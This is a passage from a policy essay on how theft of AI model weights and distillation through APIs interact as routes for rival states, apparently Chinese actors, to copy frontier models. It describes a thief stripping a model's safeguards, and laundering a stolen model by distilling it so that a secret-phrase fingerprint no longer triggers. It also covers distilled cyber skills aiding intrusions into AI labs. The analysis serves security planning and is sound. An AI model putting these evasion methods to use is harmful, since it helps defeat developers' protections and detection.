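A thief who has a model's weights can distil it without any of the limits that apply to outsiders. The lab can't ban the thief's accounts, hide the reasoning or replace the answers with an older model's. The thief can also see the probability of every possible next token, which makes each answer more informative. And the thief can remove the safeguards that kept Zhipu from copying Fable's cyber skills.

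A Chinese company could use a large stolen model to train a smaller one that runs on fewer chips, and then sell the smaller model cheaply. Covino and Delaney call this "take and transfer". The stolen model would have to run only long enough to produce the training data. This partly answers the objection about chips, though the company would still need enough of them to train the smaller model.

Distillation would also help hide the theft. If a company offered a stolen model to the public, the original developer might recognise it. Banerjee suggests that developers could train a model to respond in a special way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on models they suspect are copies. A student model distilled from the stolen one would have its own weights and might not learn that response. If outsiders noticed that the student resembled Claude, the company could say that it had trained on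 Claude's answers, which people already suspect Chinese labs of doing.

Distillation can also make theft easier. CNAS warns that if Chinese models acquire the cyber skills of the best American ones, Chinese hacking groups will be able to break into networks faster and on a larger scale. AI companies would be among the possible targets. In the decision rule, better distillation would then discourage theft by narrowing the gap but encourage it by raising the chance of success.

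For example, if distillation narrows the gap from nine months to seven but raises the chance that a theft succeeds from 20% to 30%, the expected gain from theft rises from 1.8 months to 2.1. So successful distillation doesn't necessarily make weights safer. Limiting how much distillers can learn about hacking could protect the weights even if it widens the gap.

### When better weight security encourages distillation

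Conversely, better protection of weights could push rivals towards distillation, which bypasses that protection. If theft becomes too difficult, a government that wants American capabilities has more reason to tolerate or support companies that get them through APIs.

The timing loosely fits, since Anthropic tightened the security of its weights in May 2025 and the largest campaigns it has reported took place in 2026. But over the same period Claude became more useful to copy, the market in fraudulent accounts grew, and Anthropic got better at detecting campaigns. Any of these could explain the increase. Chinese companies would also have had good commercial reasons to distil Claude even if their government could easily have stolen its weights.

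*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another possible reaction. If a country expects to be able to steal the winner's model, it matters less who wins the race to build advanced AI. Secure weights make the winner's lead last longer, which gives both sides more reason to race. The post argues that this effect is plausible but doesn't claim that it is likely.

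This reaction is hard to separate from the others. A Chinese government that could no longer rely on theft might spend more on chips and research, encourage more distillation, or both. Strong weight security still seems worthwhile because theft yields the original model, which is usually better than a distilled copy. But a lab that improves security for only its weights or only its API should expect attackers to focus more on the other.

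### What evidence would settle it

Under substitution, a state attempts theft because distillation no longer works well enough. Under parallel use, distillation and theft both increase for a shared reason, such as a chip shortage or more valuable models. Under independence, spies choose their targets for reasons that have little to do with what companies distil.

| What to look at | Substitution | Parallel use | Independence |
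|---|---|---|---|
| Theft attempts after a lab tightens its API | Rise at that lab | Rise at all valuable labs, whether or not they tighten | No consistent change |
| What the intruders look for | Skills and models that distillers can't reach | Anything useful, including what distillers can get | Whatever the service already wanted, such as staff emails |
| Contact between labs and spies | A request that follows lost access | A common plan that includes both methods | Little or none |
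| Theft attempts after a lab loosens its API | Fall | No consistent change | No consistent change |

Counting intrusion attempts at a single lab could easily mislead. Suppose that serious attempts rise from 10 in one quarter to 16 in the next at a lab that tightened its API, and from 10 to 15 at a similar lab that changed nothing. Most of the increase at the first lab probably has a cause other than the tighter API, and the remaining difference of one attempt is far too small to be evidence of substitution. The first lab may also have improved its intrusion detection at the same time as its API, and so noticed attempts it would previously have missed.

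Recent changes offer some chances to make this comparison. Anthropic strengthened its defences with Fable 5 in June 2026 and restricted new accounts further after August, while many Chinese developers reportedly moved to Google's models. If theft were a strong substitute for distillation, attempts to steal Anthropic's weights should have grown faster than attempts to steal Google's. American export controls also briefly stopped almost everyone from using Fable, but they probably didn't last long enough to affect theft, since spies can take months to recruit an insider or prepare an intrusion.

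Delays also complicate longer comparisons. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because a lab would improve its security after an attempt, but wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. A state that expects only one chance might wait for a much better model. A year without theft attempts after labs tighten their APIs would then be only weak evidence against the idea that theft is replacing distillation.

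The public evidence is good for only one kind of substitution, switching from one teacher model to another, which Zhipu did for a documented reason. No public case shows a state turning to theft because a lab had blocked distillation. CNAS and Mahmood describe both distillation and theft as ways of catching up with the United States. That is consistent with a state using them in parallel, but neither source shows that the same officials plan both. The older espionage cases are consistent with theft happening independently of distillation, but they can't show whether that has changed since labs began to defend their APIs.

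A single well-documented case could be more informative than years of statistics. Prosecutors might, for instance, obtain messages showing that a Chinese lab lost access to a model and then asked an intelligence service for its weights. Labs and the NSA may already have weaker evidence in their records of attempted intrusions, including the dates and the files that intruders searched for. They could publish yearly totals of attempts to steal released models, unreleased models and research documents without revealing how they detected them.
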